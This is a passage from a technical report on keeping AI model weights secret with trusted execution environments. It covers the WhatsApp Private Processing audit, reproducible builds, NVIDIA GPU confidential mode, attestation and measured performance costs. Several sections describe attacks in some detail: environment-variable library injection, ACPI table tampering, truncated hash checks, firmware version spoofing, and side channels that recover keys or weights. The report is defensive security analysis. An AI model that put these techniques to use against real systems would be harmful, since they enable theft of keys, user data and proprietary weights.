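The most detailed public evidence on these problems comes from WhatsApp, which uses AI to summarise private messages inside TEEs that are meant to keep out even its owner, Meta. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) reports 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. The other eight were of low severity or informational.

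The audit concerned users' messages, but several of the attacks would also expose weights, because they let the host machine's operator put their own code into a TEE that still passes attestation.

**Settings left out of the measurement.** When a WhatsApp TEE started, the host gave it a disk of configuration files that the measurement did not cover. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to programs. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. A malicious insider could have set it to their own library, disguised as a harmless data file on the same disk, and their code would have run with full privileges. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system now accepts only safe characters in these settings and checks for dangerous variables.

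The hypervisor could also attack through the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs during start-up. Hess and colleagues added a table for an invented device and used it to make the protected virtual machine write a number they chose to a memory address they chose, without changing the measurement. Meta has since installed a start-up program that checks the tables.

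Even a hash that covers every file can omit something. Meta's fingerprint for a folder of model files combined the hashes of their contents in alphabetical order of the file names, but left out the names. An insider could place a spare file next to the genuine weights, get the fingerprint approved, and later rename both files without changing their order. The TEE would then load the spare file as the model. At the time, Meta stored models in a format that can run code when a program opens it, so the spare file could have taken over the TEE. Meta fixed the loading of model files but left the fingerprint as it was, arguing that its private files contain no executable code. (The audit's summary counts the fingerprint problem as resolved, while the detailed entry marks it unresolved.)

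Disks are another source of unchecked input. Trail of Bits also found flaws in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a common Linux format for disk encryption. An attacker with access to the disks, which an operator abroad always has, could extract confidential data and change what was stored.

**Software that changes after launch.** The launch measurement records what the TEE contained when it started. An attacker who later breaks into the running system through a kernel flaw can replace programs or libraries, and Gloria Z points out that the launch state reveals little about such changes. Asking for a new quote doesn't help, because the hardware signs the same launch measurement again.

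System designers can narrow this gap. Tinfoil, which sells private AI inference, has the hardware measure a configuration file and the first program that runs at start-up. That program enforces the configuration, collects attestations from the attached GPUs and adds the results to the report. Meta regularly restarts its virtual machines, which should also remove an intruder present only in memory. However, the intruder needs to copy the weights only once and may do so before the restart.

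Some old versions of AMD's firmware have known flaws. WhatsApp's app required a minimum firmware version, but it read the version number from the attestation quote, which the firmware helps to produce. An insider could have used a known flaw to load malicious firmware that reported the newest version number and any measurement the insider chose.

AMD's design makes this false claim detectable. Each chip derives its signing key from a secret in the hardware combined with the version numbers of its firmware, so old firmware cannot sign with the key of a newer version. The certificate that AMD issues for each key contains the true version numbers, and the app now compares them with those in the quote.

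This check is essential for exported machines because the operator decides when to update the firmware. When AMD publishes a new flaw, the lab has to raise the minimum version in its key service, and the model cannot start again until the operator updates. Checking the version does not help if an attacker has extracted the chip's signing key. The key service can limit that danger by accepting only chips on a list, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines.

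**A binary may not match its source.** Reviewers read source code, but the hardware measures the compiled binary. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's engineers compiled one start-up component by hand and fetched it from internal storage. They describe how a single developer could abuse this by changing the component to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash when it checks the next piece of software. The changed component would work normally in every test, and Meta would approve its measurement. The developer would then need a malicious file whose hash matches in those 4 bytes. Finding one takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in hours. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is beyond any computer.

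### Reproducible builds, transparency logs and minimal images

In a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. One party builds and publishes the image, the others build it themselves, and all of them compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the final image. Even a detail such as a timestamp in a file can make two builds differ. Where full reproducibility is too hard, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using tools that compare a binary with its source, or a ready-made image that an independent group has checked.

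A lab that builds its own image knows which source it used, so reproducibility mainly reassures the users and the operator. The lab still has to worry about its build machine and about code from other companies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that enclave build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. The lab can detect such tampering by also building the image on a separate, clean machine and comparing the results.

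Meta does not yet have fully reproducible images. After the audit it introduced automatic builds that record where each binary came from.

A *transparency log* is a public list of approved measurements that a company can add to but can't quietly remove entries from. WhatsApp's app accepts a TEE only if its measurement is in a log kept by Cloudflare. Meta could still write a malicious image, but it would have to publish the image's measurement, and it has promised to release the logged binaries to researchers. Before the repairs, the app didn't check which log an entry came from, so an insider could have registered a malicious image in an unwatched test log. Entries also never expired, so old images with known flaws remained usable. Entries now expire after weeks or months, depending on their type, and Meta issues a list of withdrawn entries every three hours.

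Cloudflare maintains Meta's log as a simple list. The log has no Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that would let outsiders prove nobody had rewritten it, so they have to trust Cloudflare.

Logs protect prompts better than weights. Hess and colleagues describe Meta's standard as "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a while as long as somebody is likely to find it later. That may deter a company with a reputation to protect. But a lab gains little from learning a month later that its weights were stolen, so it has to rely on the checks its key service makes before releasing the decryption key.

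A *minimal image* contains only the software that the job requires, which keeps the trusted computing base small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container and adding only the necessary libraries. Meta's base image now consists of the Linux kernel, the attestation program, a narrow channel to the host and some monitoring. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, a separate audit by NCC Group (2025) found that an earlier, larger version had unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised host could have taken data out.

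Inference software is hard to shrink because it needs large libraries and a GPU driver, which in turn needs a full kernel. A model owner can leave out the shell and the package manager, but third parties wrote much of the remaining code.

### Hiding prompts and hiding weights

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run services that use attestation to protect users' data. Gloria Z finds a common pattern in their designs. The user's app requests a quote, checks it, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The company also publishes logs or source code so outsiders can find out what the approved software does.

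In WhatsApp's version, the phone sends a random number when it connects. The TEE makes a new key pair, obtains a quote that covers the public key and the number, and returns the public key and the quote in a certificate. The phone checks the quote against AMD's root key and the minimum firmware versions, which are built into the app. The steps are almost the same as in the lab's key release, except that the phone replaces the key service and a message replaces the data key.

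These services show that attestation works at large scale, but they are weak evidence that it can keep weights from an operator. Meta runs WhatsApp's models on its own infrastructure, so it has no outside operator to hide them from. It does keep the models from the public by logging only their fingerprints and showing the contents to reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Tinfoil uses public models from Hugging Face, whose weights are not secret, and fixes each one by a hash so that users can verify which model is running.

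Weights are also harder to keep secret than prompts. A prompt is in the TEE only briefly, and WhatsApp uses new keys for each connection, so an attacker who extracts one set of keys normally gets one conversation. The weights stay in memory the whole time, so one successful attack gives the attacker the whole model.

WhatsApp can also make it difficult to target a particular user. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's IP address from Meta, so an insider cannot steer a chosen user to a machine he has tampered with. This approach does not protect model weights, because every server that runs the model holds the same weights and a thief can pick whichever machine is easiest to open.

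A model owner has more control over attestation than Meta has with WhatsApp. A lab has a single key service, which it can configure to release keys only to a particular chip in a particular building, and it can change these rules within minutes. WhatsApp depends on checks in an app on a great many phones, and Meta can tighten some of them only by updating the app.

### Attesting to properties of a hidden model

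Customers and regulators cannot inspect a model whose weights are encrypted, but property attestation may let them verify claims about it. The TEE performs a task, such as testing a model or fine-tuning it on certain data, and the hardware signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. A verifier can then confirm that a particular model achieved a particular test score without seeing the weights.

Chantasantitam and colleagues built such a system, PAL\*M, for language models on an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100. Training data caused the main difficulty. Large datasets stay on the operator's disk, and training software reads their records in random order. An ordinary hash of the records would change with the order, so two honest runs would give different results. PAL\*M hashes each record separately and multiplies the hashes together in a finite number system. As with ordinary multiplication,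 the order makes no difference:

h(record 1) × h(record 2) × h(record 3) = h(record 3) × h(record 1) × h(record 2)

The product of the records' hashes alone would let the operator supply record 5 when the software had asked for record 2, as long as the operator eventually supplied every record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the position the software requested, so a swap changes the product.

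Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 percent for common operations. The overhead is much higher when data is read from disk. Computing statistics on a collection of books took 332 minutes without the measurements and 577 minutes with them. They report this as an overhead of 42.5 percent of the total time, which is a 74 percent increase over the original running time. When the same data fitted into the TEE's memory, the measurements lengthened a run of more than five hours by a few seconds.

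PAL\*M's threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks. Its proofs are also only as informative as the task, so a signed test score provides no evidence about behaviour that the test did not cover.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. It is for AI developers whose customers insist on running models on infrastructure the customers control, including government clouds that must stay within a country's borders. A developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange much like the lab's, in which a key broker issues a single-use challenge, the hardware binds the challenge to the software's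 measurement and a transport key, and the broker checks the evidence before it seals the decryption key to that TEE. The developer can withdraw access later.

A shared standard could save each developer from writing its own quote verification, which is easy to get wrong. So far it is a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and 91 public tests, all of which the reference software passes.

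The tests check the logic of the protocol, such as whether the software withholds the key when the evidence doesn't match. They use invented certificate authorities in place of those of AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't use a TEE. Developers have to test the protection on a given server to know whether it works there.

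OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which would make the kit reproducible. Even on real hardware, the broker could not tell a genuine chip from an attacker who had extracted that chip's signing key, because the signatures would be equally valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and cites published research on physical attacks.

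## Extending the protection to AI accelerators

A confidential virtual machine protects weights only while they are in the server's main processor and its memory. To run a large model at a useful speed, the software has to copy the weights to a GPU or another accelerator, which is a separate device with its own memory. The processor's TEE does not protect that memory by itself.

The operator can then look for the weights in two new places. The first is PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and plug-in devices, where an interposer can record the weights on their way to the GPU. The second is GPU memory, where the weights stay for as long as the service runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that when NVIDIA's H100 runs in ordinary mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change its memory and control registers. A malicious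 administrator could wait until the model has loaded and copy it from the GPU without attacking the processor's TEE.

An ordinary GPU, like any plug-in device, can fetch the weights only from the virtual machine's shared pages, which the hypervisor can read too.

### Native support and the bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protection.

In the *bridge* architecture, the accelerator has no TEE of its own and connects to the processor's TEE. The processor's hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can use the accelerator, for example by allowing access only from processor cores reserved for the TEE. A simpler version treats the whole virtual machine, accelerator included, as the TEE, which adds the operating system and its services to the attack surface.

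Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the bridge "not airtight" because the data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. Access rules keep other software away from the device, but they don't protect against an interposer on the PCIe connection. A secure bridge would also need encrypted memory and isolation inside the accelerator, and a way to switch off its debugging features, which is most of what native support provides. The bridge may be good enough against a malicious administrator but is weak against an operator with physical access.

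With *native support*, the accelerator has its own TEE, which can decrypt data, block outside access and sign attestations. In one version, the model owner's key goes straight to the accelerator, so the rest of the server only forwards ciphertext and the processor needs no TEE. In the other, the processor also has a TEE, which decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them on.

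NVIDIA uses two TEEs, a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and a second TEE on the GPU. The weights therefore pass through the virtual machine unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises it effectively defeats the GPU's protection as well. A model owner has to trust both NVIDIA and the CPU maker.

### How an NVIDIA GPU enters confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced the feature with the H100, the first data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation. Much of the design is secret, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's driver and their own experiments. The sequence is roughly this:

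1. *The operator switches the mode on.* The setting sits in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset.
2. *The GPU checks its firmware.* A security processor on the GPU starts first. The driver gives it further firmware through unprotected memory, and the security processor runs this firmware only if NVIDIA's signature is valid.
3. *A firewall closes.* It blocks the host from most control registers and from the "compute protected region", which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
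4. *The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys.* The driver in the confidential virtual machine negotiates a shared secret with a processor on the GPU. Both sides derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different channels and directions.
5. *The GPU attests.* It signs a report on its firmware and settings, and a verifier in the virtual machine checks the report.
6. *The virtual machine's software marks the GPU as ready.* The GPU accepts no work before this.
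7. *The weights cross over.* The virtual machine encrypts them and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of shared memory. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

Each channel also keeps a counter that enters into the encryption, so the GPU rejects replayed messages.

The GPU's compute engines are not allowed to write outside the protected region once they have used data from it. The copy engines can move data out to the host, but they encrypt it first. The GPU deletes its keys and wipes the memory before a reset makes that memory visible to the host again.

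To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register window. About 8 percent returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those 1,042 is dangerous.

Confidential mode also disables tools that could reveal what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU programs, and the GPU restricts its fine-grained timers, because an attacker could use precise timings as a side channel.

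The channels between the two TEEs still leak a little information. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and the driver encrypt commands but leave the command queue's bookkeeping data unencrypted. A hostile host can see when the driver issues commands, and may be able to make the GPU repeat or skip some. It can also infer the size of large transfers from how long they take. None of these leaks exposed the weights, and Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA.

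The weights themselves travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The relevant part of CUDA is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues rated its security as unknown and could only infer that it encrypts model data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) supports this inference. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the host and found that the decryption routine processed 8.44 gibibytes, so practically all the data had crossed in encrypted form. However, they used a newer GPU, and the weights travel in the opposite direction, from the host to the GPU.

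### Access control instead of encrypted memory

Accounts differ on whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, and NVIDIA advertises in general terms that its technology "encrypts and protects data during execution".

The H100 does not encrypt its GPU memory. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be unencrypted in that memory while the GPU works on them, and that access control protects them there. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the H100 and its successor, the H200, in the same way. It says that isolation at the PCIe connection protects the memory, and mentions encryption only for traffic between the CPU and GPU.

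There is less evidence on NVIDIA's two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Asad and Grunseid tested Blackwell, but they assumed it was secure and measured only its overhead, so their remark about encrypted memory is not a finding. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a GPU that decrypts data as it moves it into "internal protected storage", which suggests that Blackwell works like Hopper. For Rubin, NVIDIA promises only that memory is protected. A model owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted in the memory of all three generations until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

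Access control is enough against hostile software as long as the firewall works. The H100 relies on its packaging to resist physical attack. Its memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so the circuit board has no memory wires for an interposer to tap. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They exclude such attacks from their threat model. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card that also supports confidential mode, has its memory chips on the circuit board, so encryption would matter more there.

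### Models that span several GPUs

A large model does not fit on one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone of a 1-terabyte model require 13 H100s. A B200, a Blackwell GPU, has 183 gigabytes that software can use, so the same weights require six. The GPUs in a server exchange data through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, and through switches that join the links.

In tensor parallelism, a common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer. The GPUs multiply by their slices and add up their partial results at least once per layer. The links between them carry these intermediate results instead of the weights, but the results can still reveal the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W, so that y = Wx, and x contains 10,000 numbers. An observer who records 10,000 independent inputs and the matching outputs can solve for W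 exactly, and a busy service produces that many examples within minutes. Real layers have further steps that complicate the calculation, and a tap on one link may show only part of the data. Some training methods also send the weights themselves over the links.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their 2025 design, and NVIDIA has added protection for them in stages.

On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, a confidential virtual machine could at first use only one H100. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight GPUs and four switches in a single confidential virtual machine. The GPUs and the CPU still encrypt the traffic between them, but data crosses NVLink unencrypted because encryption would have slowed it too much. A model owner who uses this mode has to trust the operator not to tap the links.

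NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink. The company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that servers with B200 or B300 GPUs support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with encrypted links. According to a reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, encryption runs at or near the full speed of the link. However, Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth between B200s fell by 11 to 18 percent, depending on the type of transfer, and that the delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

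NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain that includes the connections between them. According to VentureBeat, each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice that of a Blackwell GPU. If the protection works as described, even a model with several trillion weights could run entirely within that domain.

Connections between servers remain a weak point. Network cards can normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's processor, over the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU. This also hinders a popular way of serving models, in which one group of servers processes the prompts and another generates the answers. Asad and Grunseid explain the problem but did not measure the slowdown.

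A newer standard, TDISP, should remove the need for staging buffers. With TDISP, a confidential virtual machine can accept a device into its trusted base after checking the device's attestation. The device can then access private memory directly, and hardware encrypts the PCIe connection. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standard. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver still used only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, although Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe connections in February 2026. In June 2026, the necessary hardware and driver support was still not available for the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested.

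### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

Before a lab releases the key that decrypts its weights, it needs evidence about the GPU as well as the CPU. Otherwise the operator could run the approved software in a genuine confidential virtual machine but attach a GPU in ordinary mode. Composite attestation combines the two kinds of evidence.

The GPU's identity comes from a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. A verifier in the confidential virtual machine checks the chain of five certificates between this second key and NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and queries an NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others. It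 then compares up to 64 measurements in the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the firmware and driver.

The lab also has to know that the GPU is attached to the virtual machine, because a valid processor quote and a valid GPU report could come from two different servers. The verifier connects them by getting the report from the GPU it is about to use. The processor's quote covers the verifier's code, so the lab can trust the verifier's result only if it can trust the quote. Someone who can forge the quote can therefore also pretend to have a protected GPU.

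The lab can delegate the checks to NVIDIA, whose Remote Attestation Service takes the GPU's report and the processor's measurements in a single bundle. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested Intel TDX with H100s on Google Cloud and found that the basic checks worked, but that outsiders could not independently verify some of the firmware those checks depend on. It also found that the GPU's report does not show whether the GPU is in the "ready" state.

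Even if every report is valid, an administrator can still enter the virtual machine if its software allows it. Many data centres run their programs with Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of servers. Its administrators can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues built a system that attests the AI application as well as the processor and GPU. A small module in the virtual machine's operating system requests the GPU's report and sends it with the processor's evidence to a key service in its own TEE. The module then measures the running application, and the service releases the decryption key only to a recognised application. The system also disables the functions that an administrator could use to copy the application's memory.

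NVIDIA treats attestation as a step that normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down the model's responses. In its release notes, however, NVIDIA recommends repeating attestation regularly.

### Which accelerators have a TEE

| Accelerator | TEE on the accelerator | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100, A100 and the A800 for China | No | Unprotected |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 | Yes | Unencrypted |
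| NVIDIA H800, H20 (Hopper chips for China) | Probably | Unencrypted at best |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Yes, one GPU at a time | Not applicable |
| NVIDIA B200, B300 in eight-GPU servers | Yes | Encrypted |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Protected across 72 GPUs |
| AMD Instinct, Google TPU, AWS Trainium | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Data centres still use many pre-Hopper GPUs, and an update cannot give them the feature. NVIDIA has authenticated its GPUs' firmware since the V100 and later added firmware encryption and protection against fault injection. But a GPU also needs an on-chip root of trust and measured boot to attest, and NVIDIA added these only with Hopper, so the bridge is the only option for older chips.

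The H800 and H20 share the Hopper architecture, so they probably contain the same security hardware, but NVIDIA may not support confidential mode on every version. Model owners need to check the exact product in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and mode.

For AMD, Google and AWS accelerators, a TEE on the server's processor is not evidence that the accelerator has one. AMD's SEV-SNP, for instance, is a processor feature and does not establish whether its Instinct GPUs have a TEE. A model owner would need to know whether the accelerator signs its own attestations and whether data reaches it encrypted.

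The server also needs a processor with TDX or SEV, so an H100 in a server with an older processor cannot use confidential mode. For AMD processors, Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the newer SEV-SNP because it protects against tampering with memory.

Where the hardware is in place, companies already use it to protect weights on other people's premises. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI protect proprietary models this way on customers' own Blackwell servers. NVIDIA also offers AI labs a "Confidential Bare-Metal" option, in which the lab operates and verifies a dedicated machine and the infrastructure owner stays outside the trusted boundary.

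### The cost in speed

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai. They used one server with eight B200s and an Intel processor, and ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode and once with neither. They report a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference, but their results with real models range from no loss to almost 50 percent.

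| Inference workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model, one B200, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| 72-billion-weight model, one B200, modified software | Mostly under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| 229-billion-weight model, eight B200s, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| The same model on four B200s | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight B200s, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |

Two costs account for nearly all of this. The first is a fixed charge for every command that the processor sends to the GPU. A command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. To produce one token, the processor may send nearly 200 commands:

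extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

A step produces one new token for each request the GPU is handling. With a 9-billion-weight model and eight requests at a time, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. With protection, submitting about 185 commands added 2.28 milliseconds, or about 50 percent. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and submitting them as a single package, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, packaging all of a step's commands cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

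Standard software has a related problem. After each step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the processor. In ordinary mode the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the encrypted copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU could continue. This removed nearly all of the loss on one GPU, though the first two rows of the table compare different models as well as different software. The change was not yet standard in mid-2026, so an operator who switches on confidential mode without it may lose a third of the server's output.

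The second source of overhead is encrypting traffic between GPUs. This slows the model most while it reads the prompt, when the GPUs exchange large amounts of data and have to wait for it. Long answers spread the delay over more tokens, which explains the difference between 14.4 percent and about 3 percent. Using fewer GPUs also helps. In confidential mode, four B200s delivered 96 to 97 percent of the output of eight, because this model gains little from being split further. Software can lower the overhead by reducing the traffic, but it can't eliminate it.

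Asad and Grunseid probably understate the effect on the links when GPUs combine their results. They report a 10 percent loss, but their measurements show a fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, or 16 percent.

NVIDIA tested a server with B300 GPUs running a 397-billion-weight model and found that protection reduced performance by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. The average loss across all 14 settings was about 4 percent, so the advertised "98%" of normal performance describes the better results. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected baseline without an optional feature that speeds up communication between GPUs, so the loss may be larger in practice.

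Schambach and colleagues measured much higher overhead on a single H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the overhead was 62.8 percent for one request and 35.0 percent for 64 simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid measured similar overhead on a B200 with standard software, so the software may explain more of the difference than the chip generation does.

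The overhead should shrink as models grow, at least on one GPU. A layer that is twice as wide has about four times as many weights, but the processor launches it with about the same number of commands. The GPU therefore works longer on each command, and the fixed 12 microseconds per command become a smaller share of the total time. Larger batches of requests have the same effect. However, no experiment here varied only model size, and a model too large for one GPU also incurs overhead from the encrypted links between GPUs.

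That second loss can grow with the length of the prompt. When Asad and Grunseid split a model's attention layers (which relate each token to the earlier ones) across two GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0 percent with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5 percent with 32,000. With a different model whose attention layers were not split, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent. Engineers who plan for confidential mode from the start can therefore choose an arrangement that avoids much of the traffic.

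Loading the weights is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds from processor to GPU of 51.6 gigabytes per second in ordinary mode and between 3.5 and 10 in confidential mode. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a 1-terabyte model at the same time, loading takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. A service has this delay only once, when it starts. Systems that keep moving weights or stored context between the processor and the GPU are slowed continually, and Asad and Grunseid advise against them.

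### Confidential training

NVIDIA has presented training as a use of confidential GPUs since the H100. In *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, it promises that they will shield both the training data and the model from the infrastructure's owner. Training inside a TEE would also leave no unencrypted copy on the lab's own storage.

The protection slows training more than inference because the GPUs have to combine their results constantly during training. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s. With the protection on, a training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 13 percent longer, 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. The increase was 11 percent for a model with about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. They attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

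Their summary of "10 to 13%" omits a third result. The 41-billion-weight model took 24 percent longer with protection when its numbers were in the more compact FP8 format. Even without protection, the FP8 run was slower than the ordinary one, so the configuration may have been poor.

These results are for a single server. Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs across many servers, and confidential mode blocks direct network access to GPU memory between those servers. Training software also saves the unfinished weights to disk at intervals, and a confidential system has to encrypt each copy before it leaves the TEE. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, and the eight-GPU figures do not show how it would perform. Running a finished model on someone else's Blackwell server is therefore much closer to routine use than training a frontier model there.

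### What operators and engineers give up

In confidential mode, engineers lose most of their tools for finding out why a GPU program is slow. They can still observe activity on the CPU and measure overall speed, but they can't trace individual programs on the GPU. The GPU's timers can even return negative durations. Inference software often uses these timers at start-up to compare several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest. If the measurements are unusable, it may choose a slow version, so developers had to switch it to a different clock.

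Asad and Grunseid could trace individual commands only by turning on the GPU's debug mode. A lab's key service should refuse to release real weights to a GPU in that mode, so engineers have to reproduce faults on a separate machine with a model that isn't secret.

Some hardware features also become unavailable. On the H100, CENSUS could not use the mode that divides one GPU among several customers. On the B200, the switches can no longer send the same data to several GPUs at once, which some fast routines depend on.

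Confidential mode has little effect on memory or power use. It reserves a fixed 700 megabytes on a B200, less than half a percent of the GPU's memory, and the GPU draws slightly less power when it has to wait for encryption.

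## Attacks through software

A malicious administrator, or a remote intruder who has taken over the host, controls the hypervisor without opening the server's case. A TEE should protect against both. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications from 2022 to 2026 on flaws in the main designs for confidential virtual machines, eight on AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX. Most of the publications concern software-only attacks.

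Attacks through software break one of three assumptions: that a program's observable behaviour does not reveal its secrets, that the hypervisor cannot use its remaining powers to change what the program does, or that only the chip maker's firmware runs on the chip.

### A 256-bit key or a terabyte of weights

The operator already has the encrypted weights on disk, so an attacker can try to steal the data key that decrypts them instead of the weights themselves. The key is typically 256 bits long, and a 1-terabyte weights file is about 31 billion times as large.

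Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, sent data through a hidden channel between two partitions of one GPU at about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate:

- a key takes 256 ÷ 8,500 = 0.03 seconds
- the weights take 8 trillion ÷ 8,500 = 941 million seconds, or about 30 years

The channel also transmitted 1.5 percent of the bits incorrectly, which would leave 120 billion errors in the copied weights unless the sender added error correction. It required a cooperating program on the sending side, so an attacker who only observes a program that isn't cooperating can't count on 8,500 bits per second.

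An attacker can also take control of the TEE by getting an administrator login inside the confidential virtual machine, then copy the unencrypted weights out over the network within minutes. An attack that gives the attacker a key or a login is therefore far more dangerous to a large model than one that reads the weights bit by bit.

### Observing a program from outside

Processors have performance counters, which count events such as branches taken and cache misses to help engineers tune software. On AMD's third- and fourth-generation server processors, the hypervisor can read these counters while an SEV-SNP virtual machine is running. Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) exploited this in an attack called CounterSEVeillance, in which they interrupted the virtual machine after every instruction (single-stepping) and read the counters each time.

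If a program that signs messages multiplies only when the next bit of its secret key is 1, someone who can count the multiplications at each step can work out the key. Gast and colleagues recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key this way from a single signature by Mbed TLS, a common cryptographic library, in under eight minutes.

Intel anticipated single-stepping and built a detector into TDX that checks for interrupts too close together. In TDXdown (2024), Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth slowed the processor down so that one instruction took long enough to look normal. They also found that the countermeasure leaked how many instructions the virtual machine had executed, and used this to recover signing keys from the library wolfSSL.

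The standard defence is constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. Cryptographers have written their libraries this way for years, with occasional lapses like these two. Neural networks have much of the same protection without being designed for it, because a matrix multiplication takes the same steps whatever the weights are.

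The exceptions are in the smaller functions between the multiplications. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how a hostile operating system recovered weights from an SGX enclave by tracking which memory pages the program used. An activation function bends each neuron's output along a curve, and some libraries use different code for different parts of the curve. Take a neuron with one input x that computes wx + b, and a library that switches code when the result passes 0 and again when it passes 10. If the attacker sees the switches at x = 2 and x = 7, then:

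2w + b = 0 and 7w + b = 10, so w = 2 and b = −4
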